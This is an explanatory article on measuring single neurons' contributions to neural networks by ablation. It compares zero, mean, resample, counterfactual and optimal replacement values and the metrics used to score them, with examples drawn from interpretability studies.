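# Measuring what a single neuron contributes: ablation, change in loss and path-based attribution

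## What does it mean to remove a neuron and measure the change in loss?

Researchers use ablation to estimate how much one part of a trained neural network, which can be as small as a single neuron, contributes to the network's behavior. They disable the part, run the rest of the network as usual, and record how much worse the predictions become. They usually measure this by the change in loss, where loss is the measure of error that training reduces. This gives one number per neuron. Engineers use it to decide which neurons they can prune. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks compute their answers, use it to check whether a neuron does what its activity suggests.

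The change in loss from removing a neuron is simple to measure but harder to interpret. It depends on the inputs, the value that replaces the neuron's output, the measure of damage, and what the other neurons can do without it. Other methods, such as integrated gradients and Shapley values, divide an output among the neurons and can rank the same neurons quite differently.

### Neurons, layers and loss

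A neural network computes its output using many neurons, which all perform the same kind of calculation. Each neuron takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. One common function, the ReLU, replaces negative sums with 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged; GELU is a smoother variant. The result is the neuron's activation, which varies with the network's input even though the weights and biases stay fixed after training.

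The loss is a single number that measures the network's error. A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Its loss on one prediction is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, a probability of 0.5 a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.05 a loss of 3.0. The gradient gives, for each number inside the network, the rate at which the loss changes when that number changes by a tiny amount. Training repeatedly computes the gradient for the weights and moves them a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Researchers can also compute a gradient for an activation, but it describes only tiny changes, and switching a neuron off is usually a large one.

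Most current language models are transformers. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, describe the architecture compactly. At each token position the model keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream, which is the sum of the outputs of all previous layers. Attention layers add to it by moving information between positions. Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers work on each position separately and hold about two thirds of the parameters. An MLP layer takes the current value x of the stream, after a normalising step, computes the activations a of its neurons, and projects them back down to the width of the stream:

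a = σ(Ux + b)

output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ + c

Here σ is the nonlinear function, U and b hold the neurons' incoming weights and biases, vᵢ is the list of neuron i's outgoing weights, and c is a constant. Each neuron adds a fixed direction vᵢ to the stream, scaled by its activation aᵢ. Replacing aᵢ with a value r therefore changes the layer's output by exactly (r − aᵢ)vᵢ. The effect on later layers has no such simple formula, because each of them recomputes its output from the altered stream.

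The nonlinear function in an MLP layer acts on each neuron's activation separately. The residual stream's individual coordinates have no such special standing, because any rotated set of coordinates would describe it equally well. Gurnee and colleagues argue that this difference makes single neurons more likely to be meaningful on their own. It doesn't guarantee it, since they also found many neurons in early layers that respond to a large variety of unrelated word sequences.

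Strictly, a neuron in a language model is one activation aᵢ of an MLP layer, but researchers also use the word more loosely. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, use it for one dimension of any component's output, so a single layer block of the language model BERT has 768 neurons. In convolutional networks, which process images by sliding small filters across them, the "unit" is usually a whole feature map, the grid of activations that one filter produces. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, define a neuron as a row or column of a weight matrix and deactivate it by setting those weights to zero. Zeroing the incoming weights and the bias has the same effect as setting the activation to 0 for a ReLU or GELU neuron, but not for a sigmoid neuron, which would then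 output 0.5.

The number of neurons in a model depends heavily on how a neuron is defined. Gurnee and colleagues put the number in a model with 6.9 billion parameters at about 524,000. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, count more than 1.1 billion in a model with 72 billion parameters. The second model has about ten times the parameters but some two thousand times the neurons, so a finding about "one neuron" under one definition may not hold under the other.

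### The procedure

The experiment takes six steps.

1. Choose a set of inputs, for instance a few thousand passages of text.
2. Run the intact model on each input x and record the loss L(x).
3. Choose a neuron i and a replacement value r. Zero is the simplest; averages and values from other inputs are common alternatives, and the choice can change the result a good deal.
4. Run the model again on the same inputs. When the computation reaches neuron i, overwrite its activation with r, usually at every token position, and let all later layers run on whatever they then receive.
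5. Subtract the intact loss from the ablated loss, input by input.
6. Average the differences.

In symbols:

Δᵢ = average over x of [ L(x with aᵢ = r) − L(x) ]

The model predicts worse without the neuron if Δᵢ is positive, and better if it is negative. The weights never change, and the neuron is back in place for the next test. Each neuron needs its own run over the inputs, which takes a lot of compute when a model has hundreds of thousands of neurons.

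*Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) uses the simplest form of the overwriting step, setting r = 0 for a whole set of neurons at once. This removes the terms aᵢvᵢ from the layer's output and leaves the other neurons in that layer unchanged. Neurons in later layers receive a different stream and respond to it.

Gurnee and colleagues measured the effect of ablating single neurons. They trained simple classifiers on activations to find neurons that respond to one property of a text, including some that are active on French. In a model with 70 million parameters and about 12,000 neurons, fixing one French neuron at 0 raised the loss on French sequences by 8% on average. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, ablating one neuron raised it by 0.2%. The loss on other kinds of text barely changed in these tests. The size of the measured effect depended heavily on the choice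 of inputs. If French had made up one percent of a mixed test set, the 8% increase would have shrunk to less than a tenth of a percent of the average loss.

One remedy is to consider a neuron's impact on each input separately before averaging. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024), which deals with image classifiers, defines this per-input impact and then computes the share of the total that comes from the fraction β of inputs on which the neuron is most active. If every input contributed equally, that share would be β. A larger share means that the impact is concentrated on the inputs that activate the neuron most.

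### Choosing the metric

The procedure works with any score of the model's output, not only the loss, and different scores can lead to different conclusions about the same ablation.

The loss on the true labels depends only on the probability the model gives the correct token. Some papers report it as perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, which makes large increases look much larger. Qin and colleagues use the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between ablated and intact perplexity, which equals the change in loss divided by 2.30. Their threshold for a critical set of neurons is 1, which corresponds to a tenfold rise in perplexity, or an increase of 2.3 in loss per token. In Gemma-7B, masking three neurons raised the perplexity on Wikipedia text from 9.98 to 6.25 × 10²¹, which means the loss per token rose from 2.3 to about 50. Guessing uniformly among 250,000 tokens would give a loss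 of only 12.4, so the masked model was putting nearly all its probability on wrong tokens. The change in loss has no upper limit and can exceed the entire improvement that training made over uniform guessing.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence ignores the labels and compares the model's complete list of probabilities before ablation, p, with the list afterwards, q:

KL = Σ p(v) · ln[ p(v) / q(v) ], summed over all tokens v

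KL divergence is never negative, so it counts an improvement as a deviation like any other. If labels were drawn at random from the intact model's distribution p, the expected change in loss would equal the KL divergence, Σ p(v)[ln p(v) − ln q(v)], where q is the ablated model's distribution. Apart from chance in sampling, an ablation can therefore lower the loss only where p differs from the true distribution of labels. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider KL divergence a good choice when the full output is of interest, but warn that it also tracks variation a researcher may not care about.

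For narrower tasks they trust the logit difference most. Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities by exponentiating and rescaling them. Suppose a text mentions John and Mary, and the model must predict whom John gives something to. The logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John" measures how strongly the model favours the right name. The subtraction cancels the effect of a neuron that merely promotes names in general. The logit difference is also roughly linear in what each component adds to the residual stream. However, it can rise because the wrong answer's logit fell, which general damage to the model can cause.

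Probabilities behave differently because they depend exponentially on logits. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) reports an ablation on both scales, using 1,000 states of a number puzzle in which two cells each allowed only one digit. Replacing the activation of the neuron or neurons tied to one cell with their average lowered the correct digit's logit by 11.4 and its probability by 0.59, while the logit for the other cell rose by 0.66. Other things equal, a fall of 11.4 divides the odds by about 90,000. A fall of 20 would have changed the probability by almost the same amount, since a probability cannot go below zero.

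The choice of metric can also change where an effect appears to be located. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports tests of factual recall in GPT-2 XL that replaced MLP outputs at different token positions. A ratio measuring how heavily the effect falls on the last token of the subject was 4.33 when measured by probability and 1.22 by logit difference. The figures were 1.74 and 0.77 when the prompt was corrupted in a different way.

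Accuracy is the coarsest of the common metrics because it changes only when the model's top answer changes. A neuron can contribute substantially and still score 0 if the remaining neurons are enough to keep the same answer on top. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend continuous metrics for exploratory work and reserve accuracy for confirming that a proposed mechanism works as a whole.

### Necessity, sufficiency and share

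Researchers use a single change in loss to answer three different questions. The first is whether the neuron is necessary, meaning that the behaviour breaks when only that neuron is removed. The second is whether it is sufficient, meaning that restoring only that neuron brings the behaviour back when the rest is disabled. The third is what share of the output is due to the neuron, if the shares of all neurons must add up to the whole.

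Ablation tests whether a neuron is necessary, given the neurons that remain. Testing whether it is sufficient requires the reverse experiment. Heimersheim and Nanda describe both experiments using a clean prompt that elicits the behaviour and a corrupted prompt that does not. Noising copies activations from the corrupted run into the clean run to see what breaks the behaviour, and denoising copies clean activations into the corrupted run to see what restores it. Neither result implies the other. For contributions to be treated as shares, they must sum to the difference between the actual output and the output at a reference input. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) state this requirement, known as completeness, as an equation in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*.

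Two toy networks show how much the answers can differ. Each has two neurons with activations h1 = h2 = 1 and a baseline of 0, so removing a neuron means setting its activation to 0. Network A outputs min(h1 + h2, 1), so either neuron alone is enough to produce an output of 1. Network B outputs max(h1 + h2 − 1, 0), so it needs both neurons to produce an output of 1. The loss is 1 minus the output, so it rises by as much as the output falls.

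| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Output with both neurons | 1 | 1 |
| Output with one neuron | 1 | 0 |
| Output with neither | 0 | 0 |
| Change in loss from removing either neuron | 0 | 1 |
| Change in loss from removing both | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of the two single removals | 0 | 2 |
| Output gained by restoring one neuron alone | 1 | 0 |

In network A, removing either neuron alone reduces the output by 0, but removing both eliminates the output, so a zero effect does not show that a neuron does nothing. In network B, removing either neuron alone reduces the output by 1, so the two effects add up to twice the total output. The interaction, which is the joint effect minus the sum of the separate effects, is +1 in A and −1 in B. The pattern reverses when one neuron is restored after both have been removed, which recovers the full output in A and none of it in B. Because the two neurons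 in each network play identical roles, any rule that treats identical neurons equally and makes their shares add up to the total output must give each neuron one half, a value that does not appear in the table.

Shrikumar and colleagues used a network of the same form as A to show how simple methods fail under saturation. With both inputs at 1, setting either to 0 leaves the output unchanged. The gradient is also zero once the inputs sum to more than 1, so it misses their contribution too. Heimersheim and Nanda treat the same pair of structures as an OR gate and an AND gate. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) add a third type, the ADDER gate, in which contributions simply sum, so the interaction is zero and the effects of single ablations add up. They prove that noising recovers complete AND and ADDER gates but incomplete OR gates, while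 denoising recovers complete OR and ADDER gates but incomplete AND gates. In the language models they examined, OR gates typically linked backup paths for the same function, and AND gates often joined paths for different functions that are all needed.

Qin and colleagues report a result seemingly similar to network A's in a 70-billion-parameter model. They masked three critical neurons one after another while the model answered a question about the capital of France. The probability of "Paris" was 0.74 with the first neuron masked, 0.46 with two masked, and 0.000005 with all three masked. The second removal raised the loss by about 0.5 and the third by about 11.4. This suggests that any one of the three neurons is enough to sustain the answer, but because the neurons were removed in only one order, it is also possible that removing the third alone would have done most of the damage. Distinguishing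 these possibilities requires removing the neurons in other orders, or at least removing each one on its own.

### The 2018 dispute over single units

A well-known disagreement about image classifiers turned on what a small change in an overall score means. Earlier work had drawn attention to units that respond strongly to one class or object. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, tested whether such units matter more than others. They used a small fully connected network trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer network trained on the larger ImageNet collection. A unit was a single neuron in the first network and a whole feature map in the other two, and they ablated it by clamping its activation to zero. For each unit they computed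 a selectivity index:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's mean activation on the class that excites it most and μ_rest its mean activation on all other classes. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one.

Selectivity was a poor predictor of how much removing a unit raised test loss. On MNIST the Spearman rank correlation between the two, on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.095. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing more selective feature maps tended to do less damage. On ImageNet, removing selective maps hurt no more than removing others. The CIFAR-10 figure is harder to interpret because selectivity increased with depth and ablations in early layers did more damage. When Morcos and colleagues computed the correlation layer by layer, the vast majority of the negative relation came from early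 layers, and later layers showed none. They concluded that methods that explain networks through highly selective units may be misleading.

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) measured the loss of accuracy for each class as well as overall. They removed units from two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet18, trained on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of scenes in 365 categories. Their best-known case is a unit in AlexNet that responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy on Places only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% on youth hostels and by 15% on bedrooms. The overall drop is small because it is averaged over all classes. With equal numbers of test images per class, a loss of 23 points in one class out of 365 lowers overall accuracy by 0.06 points. Removing another unit, sensitive to waterfalls,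 halved accuracy on the waterfall class. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removal lowered accuracy on some class by over 10 points, though no single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point.

They confirmed that a unit's selectivity predicts overall damage badly, but found that it predicts the largest drop in any one class fairly well. A classifier given only a unit's selectivity for each class picked the worst-hit of 365 classes correctly 38% of the time. When they chose units greedily to hurt a given class, removing the top five lowered that class's accuracy by about 28 points and removing the top ten lowered it by more than 40, whereas removing random sets of units made a negligible difference.

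The largest accuracy drop among 365 classes needs a comparison, because the maximum of so many noisy differences will look sizeable even for a meaningless intervention. Zhou and colleagues therefore rotated the layer's coordinates at random, zeroed one rotated coordinate and rotated back, which removes a random mixture of units. They then picked the worst class in the same way. Removing real units caused larger maximum drops than removing random directions, so the concentration of damage on particular classes is a property of the individual units. For overall accuracy, the gap was so small that the researchers had to magnify the scale a thousandfold to show it.

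As Zhou and colleagues pointed out, the two papers' measurements are compatible, but they left open whether networks need selective units at all. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, argued that single-unit ablation cannot answer this, because the network was trained with the unit present and because other units carrying the same information can mask the effect of removing it. They instead put selectivity into the training objective and raised or lowered it. Lowering it raised the test accuracy of a ResNet18 on the Tiny ImageNet dataset by more than 2%. A ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10 tolerated a 2.5-fold reduction without losing accuracy, and a reduction to nearly zero with a drop of about 2%. Raising selectivity hurt accuracy in every model they tried. In a companion paper, *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), they stated that ablation measures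 the effect of inactivating a neuron in a finished network, and that testing whether the network had to learn such a neuron requires experiments on training.

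## What value should stand in for the removed activation?

Morcos and colleagues clamped a unit to zero to inactivate it, and networks A and B also used zero as their baseline. Zero is a natural choice for a ReLU neuron that is silent on most inputs, because the rest of the network has often run with that value. Other neurons are never near zero, so setting one to zero gives the later layers a value they never received in training, in addition to removing the information its activation carried about the input. The change in loss combines both effects, and how much each contributes depends on the replacement value.

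### Five replacement values

Let aᵢ(x) be the activation of neuron i on input x, and let D be the set of inputs a researcher has chosen. Researchers commonly use five values for r.

| Ablation | Value r written on input x | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | How much worse does the network predict if the neuron adds nothing and no other part adjusts? |
| Mean | average of aᵢ(x′) over all x′ in D | How much does the activation's variation from input to input matter? |
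| Resample | aᵢ(x′), with x′ drawn from D at random | How much does it matter that the activation comes from this input and not another? |
| Counterfactual | aᵢ(π(x)), where π(x) is a chosen partner of x | How much does the neuron's response to one particular difference matter? |
| Optimal | the constant r* that does the least damage over D | How well could the network do with no information about the input from this neuron? |

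The effect of replacing an activation with a mean depends on the reference set D used to compute that mean. If every input in D asks for a capital city, the mean preserves whatever the neuron does on all such questions and removes only the differences among them. A mean over general web text could remove the shared part as well. The mean can also depend on token position. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) computed a separate mean for each position from 20,000 prompts of varying length. They pooled the late positions because the mean at the last position of the longest prompt would be the activation from that single prompt, and would identify it.

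Counterfactual patching requires pairing every input with a second input, which supplies the replacement activation. For a sentence about John and Mary, the second input can be the same sentence with two other names, so that nearly every position holds the same token. The replacement then depends on the original input and can still carry much of its information. Li and Janson call this a partial ablation. They classify zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation as total ablations because the replacement is independent of the input.

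Li and Janson introduced the optimal constant. If M(x) is the intact model's list of output probabilities, then

r* = the value of r that minimises the average over x of KL between M(x) and M(x with aᵢ = r)

There is no closed formula for r*. They start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

### A neuron that sits near 2.5

A small example shows how much the results of zero and mean ablation can differ. Suppose a network chooses between two answers, and a neuron's activation a is 2.4, 2.5 and 2.6 on three inputs. The logit difference in favour of the right answer is 2a − 2, so the loss is ln(1 + e^−(2a − 2)).

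| Replacement | Value written | Average loss | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4, 2.5, 2.6 | 0.0492 | |
| Zero | 0 | 2.1269 | +2.08 |
| Mean | 2.5 | 0.0486 | −0.0006 |
| Resample | one of the three at random | 0.0492 on average | 0 |

Setting the neuron to zero lowers the probability of the right answer from about 0.95 to about 0.12, so the neuron looks vital, but it seems to contribute little when we set it to its mean instead, because the loss barely changes.

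Both numbers are correct. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, separates an activation into its average μ and a deviation δ(x) from that average. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. In an MLP layer, the average part adds the same vector μvᵢ to the stream on every input, as the layer's constant c does. An engineer could delete the neuron in the example, add 2.5vᵢ to c, and have a network that works almost as before, because the network uses the neuron's constant contribution but depends very little on how its activation varies with the input.

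Real models contain such values. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a few extremely large coordinates of the residual stream that hardly vary with the input. Setting them to zero increased perplexity enormously, while setting them to their means caused no loss of performance. The paper concludes that they act as biases. Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026), in *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, found the same contrast for register tokens, which are extra tokens that some image models process alongside the pieces of the image. Zeroing them reduced classification accuracy by up to 36.6 percentage points. Replacing them with means, noise or registers from other images kept performance within about one point of the original. These experiments replaced stream coordinates and whole tokens rather than single neurons, but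 the arithmetic is the same.

The mean also has a weakness, because it may be a value that the neuron never outputs. For example, a neuron that outputs 0 on half its inputs and 10 on the rest has a mean of 5. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) gives a geometric version for components that output several numbers, where if the outputs lie on a circle, their mean lies at the centre.

Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, proposed replacing a neuron's activation with its most common value, which they call the peak. They removed random sets of attention neurons (coordinates of a head's output before its last projection) from four models. With half of these neurons removed, the loss of the language model Mistral 7B rose from 1.89 to 2.35 with peaks, 2.43 with means and 2.49 with zeros. Values taken from random text raised it to between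 4.5 and 5.9. Most of the neurons had activations centred on zero, which explains why the three constants gave such similar losses. In an image model, however, the three were statistically indistinguishable, and in RoBERTa, a model that fills in masked words, values from random tokens did the least damage once 90% of the neurons were removed.

### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson split the damage from a replacement into two parts. Deletion removes information that later layers could have used to distinguish the input x from other inputs. Spoofing inserts misleading information. The replacement may make the model treat x as a different input x′. It may also contradict what the remaining components carry about x, which can push later activations into ranges that never occurred in training.

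Their example is a classifier with two possible inputs that relies entirely on one component. It outputs the probabilities (1, 0) on the first input and (0, 1) on the second. If the component carried no information, the sensible output would be (0.5, 0.5), and the KL divergence from the intact output would be ln 2, or 0.69. If the component's value is instead replaced with its value from the other input, the classifier puts probability 1 on the wrong answer and the divergence is infinite. The component carries one bit of information in both cases. Resample ablation would draw the other input's value half the time, so its average divergence would also be infinite.

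Pochinkov and colleagues similarly assume that an ablation removes computed information and also adds noise by moving the model away from its usual activations. They expect the damage from lost information to be the same for every constant, and the damage from noise to grow with the constant's distance from the neuron's default value. On either account, a researcher who wants to know what information a neuron supplies should choose the replacement that does the least damage beyond removing that information.

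### Why the optimal constant gives the smallest gap

Li and Janson prove that no total ablation can do less damage than the optimal constant. Define

g(r) = average over x in D of the loss when aᵢ = r

where "loss" means the divergence from the intact model's predictions. Any total ablation draws r from some distribution that ignores x. Zero ablation always draws 0, mean ablation always draws the mean, and resample ablation draws a random activation from D. Because r and x are independent, the average loss for a given r still runs over the whole of D and equals g(r). The gap for the method is therefore the average of g(r) over the values it draws. Since r* is the point where g is lowest, g(r*) ≤ g(r) for every r, and an average of numbers that are all at least g(r*) cannot be smaller than g(r*). So

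gap(optimal) ≤ gap(zero), gap(mean), gap(resample)

The proof doesn't cover counterfactual patching, where r changes with x and can leak useful information.

Any excess over the optimal gap is therefore spoofing. The constant r* carries no more information about the input than 0 or the mean does, yet the model performs better with it, so the extra damage from using 0 or the mean cannot come from lost information. The optimal gap may itself include some spoofing, because every value the neuron could take might carry some meaning for the later layers, so it is an upper bound on the deletion effect. No total ablation can give a tighter one.

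The argument works for any measure of loss, but the measure affects what r* means. If the three-input example used the loss on the true labels, setting the neuron to 10 would make the logit difference 18 and the loss almost 0, compared with 0.0492 for the intact network. Larger constants would lower the loss further, so no best constant would exist, and the search would be improving the network instead of removing part of it. When the loss is measured against the intact model's predictions, the best constant is 2.49 and the gap is 0.0006. Li and Janson chose that comparison partly to avoid this problem and partly because a full list of probabilities contains more information per prompt than one observed label. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, fits its optimal constants to the task's cross-entropy loss, so it can select different values from theirs.

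The mean is the optimal constant if the output is linear in the activation, with coefficients independent of it, and damage is measured by squared distance. Mean ablation also does no more damage than resampling if g is convex, because the loss at an average value is then at most the average of the losses. Neither condition necessarily holds in a deep network.

### The test on GPT-2 small

The proof gives an ordering but not the sizes, which Li and Janson measured in GPT-2 small. They used prompts where the model must name the person who receives something, as in the John and Mary example. They ablated the model's 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks one at a time. For counterfactual patching, they replaced the names with other names chosen at random.

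| | Zero | Mean | Resample | Counterfactual | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap | 0.0584 | 0.0405 | 0.0559 | 0.0296 | 0.0035 |
| Optimal gap as a share of this gap, median component | 11.1% | 33.0% | 17.7% | 88.9% | 100% |
| Rank correlation with counterfactual patching | 0.590 | 0.825 | 0.828 | 1 | 0.907 |

By their reasoning, spoofing accounts for at least 89% of the zero gap for the median component, 67% of the mean gap and 82% of the resample gap. A researcher who read the zero gap as lost information would overestimate that loss about ninefold. Ranking components by importance under zero ablation gives only a moderate match to the ranking from counterfactual patching, and optimal ablation gives the closest match.

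How much that agreement proves depends on whether counterfactual patching is a good standard. Li and Janson consider it the best of the earlier methods where researchers can construct suitable partners, but they found signs of spoofing there too. The average gap under counterfactual patching is more than eight times the optimal one, but the two are close for the median component, so some components must have far larger counterfactual gaps. In a related experiment, they searched for a subnetwork of 1,000 connections that could do the task with replacement values for everything else. The remaining gap was 32% lower with optimal constants than with counterfactual values, even though the constants carried no information about the prompt.

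These components are heads and MLP blocks, not neurons. At each position, a head in GPT-2 small outputs 64 numbers and an MLP block outputs 768, so gradient descent can adjust many numbers to find a harmless constant. For a single neuron, it can adjust only one number per position. The inequality still holds for neurons, but the percentages could be quite different.

The choice also affects how useful a ranking is. On the same task in GPT-2 small, *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested whether ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone could identify backup heads, which take over when other heads fail. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the ranking scored 0.603 with zeros, 0.691 with resampled values and 0.753 with means.

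### Twelve neurons that passed the usual checks

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) provides the clearest example for MLP neurons. The first of its two studies gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, ten questions about capital cities, each with two lettered options. Yavuz measured the logit difference between the two letters, called the answer margin in the paper, and intervened only at the last token of the prompt.

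Yavuz ranked the neurons of layers 14 and 21 by a gradient estimate of their effect, then zeroed them one at a time to measure the real effect. Yavuz selected the six neurons with the largest measured effects and the next six by the estimate. Zeroing all twelve lowered the margin by 27%, with a 95% interval from 26% to 30%. Zeroing twelve random neurons, matched by layer, changed it by about 0%.

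The group of twelve neurons also passed more demanding checks. Yavuz measured the effect of each of its 4,096 subsets. The sum of the single-neuron effects predicted a subset's effect almost perfectly (R² = 0.99, slope 1.00), and no pair interacted above the threshold. Effects on rephrased questions correlated with effects on the originals at 0.96 to 1.00. One neuron in layer 14 was the strongest for all ten questions, even when the options were swapped. Without further tuning, the group lowered the margin by 24% on ten new questions, while a random group raised it by about 1%. Repeating the whole selection on the new questions gave the same pattern and the same strongest neuron.

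Yavuz then replaced the twelve activations with their values from other capital questions. The margin changed by 0% when the other question had the same correct letter and by −1%, a slight improvement, when it had the other letter. Replacing the activations with their mean over other questions also changed the margin by about 0%. These changes were small because the activations varied little between questions. Their median size was 2.53, and their median deviation from the mean on the other questions was 0.12, so zeroing changed each neuron's contribution to the stream about twenty times as much as replacing it with the mean did.

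These neurons therefore show no sign of carrying information about Paris or Stockholm. They supply a nearly constant signal that the answer depends on. The earlier checks were unlikely to reveal this. Removing a constant signal subtracts nearly the same vector from the stream on every question, so we would expect similar effects on rephrased and new questions. A random control shows only that removing just any twelve neurons doesn't produce the same effect.

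The twelve neurons may still do something specific to this kind of prompt. All the replacement values came from capital questions in the same format, so the experiment could not detect a signal that those questions share, such as one for answering with a letter. It also covers only one model with 0.6 billion parameters, twenty questions and one random group per question, and it measures a logit margin instead of the loss. These limits don't weaken the contrast between 27% and zero, because both figures come from the same neurons on the same questions. But other groups of neurons can behave differently. In Yavuz's second study, on questions that require two steps, replacing the activations of neurons chosen by zero ablation with values from other questions did about as much damage as setting them to zero.

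### When zero and mean ablation agree

Some studies have found that the choice of replacement value hardly matters. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) tested seven language models on 67 grammatical phenomena. For each phenomenon, they found the 1% of units (coordinates of the residual stream, not MLP neurons) whose activations best separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. They then ablated those units together and measured how often the model still preferred the grammatical sentence.

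Across the phenomena, the accuracy drops under zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.988 to 0.999 in five of the models, but at 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2 XL. In the five models, the mean activations were about 0.00001 to 0.0001 in size, so mean ablation replaced activations with almost the same number as zero ablation. In GPT-2 XL, where the correlation was lowest, the means were often far from zero. Kryvosheieva and colleagues describe the mean as taken over all units in all layers. If every unit shared that one number, positive and negative activations would cancel and bring it close to zero even where individual units' activations were not. The high correlations are evidence only that two nearly equal replacements have nearly equal effects, so they don't establish that a unit with a large mean can safely be set to zero.

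Switching from zero ablation to mean ablation changed the results for the random control units more than for the selected units. Zeroing the selected units lowered accuracy by 7.61 points on average, compared with 1.68 for random units. With mean ablation, the drops were 7.88 and 5.82 points. The difference between the two groups, which is the evidence that these particular units matter for grammar, therefore shrank from 5.9 points to 2.1.

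Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) compared three replacement values for MLP neurons in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They tested whether language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning depend on different neurons. For each of 46 tasks, they selected the top 0.1% of neurons, about 1,770 in Qwen2.5-32B, and ablated them while the model did a different task. The counterfactual values came from a minimally changed version of the problem with a different correct answer. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points, first on other tasks in the same domain and then on tasks in other domains.

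| Domain of the ablated neurons | Counterfactual | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

Every replacement does more damage within a domain than outside it, so the qualitative conclusion holds, but the amount of damage varies. For physical reasoning, the within-domain loss is 14.9, 1.8 or 3.7 points, depending on the replacement. Zero ablation does more damage than mean ablation in two domains and less in the other two, so no simple conversion between them would work.

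Counterfactual values do the most damage because, as Han and colleagues point out, they push the model toward the answer to the other problem. In Li and Janson's terms, this is deliberate spoofing. The way Han and colleagues chose the neurons probably also contributed, because they used a gradient estimate of this same counterfactual effect, which favours neurons for which the effect is large.

### Is one replacement right in general?

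Li and Janson argue that the choice of replacement follows from the definition of importance. They define a component's importance as how far the model falls short of its original predictions when that component supplies no information about the input and everything else stays fixed. Among replacements that meet these conditions, the one with the best performance best isolates the effect of the missing information, because any that perform worse add damage of their own. They also object to counterfactual patching as a general tool, because many inputs lack a natural partner. For example, the "not" in "Paris is not a city" shifts every later token by one position, so patching its activations into "Paris is a city" would replace the activation at "city" with the one at "a".

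Han and colleagues prefer counterfactual values because these stay within the range the model normally produces, whereas zeros and means may not. This is also a reason to distrust an optimal constant, because its definition doesn't require that the neuron ever produce that value. Li and Janson judge the constant by how well the later layers work with it, not by whether it is typical.

Others defend zero ablation as the right test for a different question. *Thinking Sparks!* uses it to ask what happens when a group of heads is switched off completely, and treats a large effect only as evidence that the model needs the group under complete removal. It also chose zero because mean ablation often distinguished poorly between groups in preliminary runs. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026), which ablates neurons in models that score other models' answers, chose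 zero because mean ablation gave more variable results. These practical reasons are weak, since zero ablation of Yavuz's twelve neurons gave large, stable and repeatable effects that had nothing to do with the content of the questions.

Even in pruning, where the deleted neuron outputs nothing, the replacement value doesn't have to be zero. When deleting neuron i, the engineer can add r*vᵢ to the layer's constant c without adding any computation. The zero gap therefore measures the damage from pruning without this adjustment, and the optimal gap measures the damage with it. Resampled values can't be built into c because they change from run to run.

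Researchers haven't settled on one method. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value for the model, but uses it in the main experiments and repeats them with mean activations. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (September 2026) treats the replacement as part of an experiment's specification and lists resample, mean and optimal ablation as alternatives.

The proof supports Li and Janson on the question they pose, which is how much a neuron's information about the input matters. The optimal constant gives the best estimate of this available from a total ablation, and other total ablations overstate it. But researchers can sensibly ask other questions. Someone studying whether a neuron tracks grammatical number needs a counterfactual that changes only the number. Someone studying whether the network relies on a neuron's constant contribution needs both the zero and mean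 ablation results, since neither alone separates that contribution from the effect of the neuron's variation.

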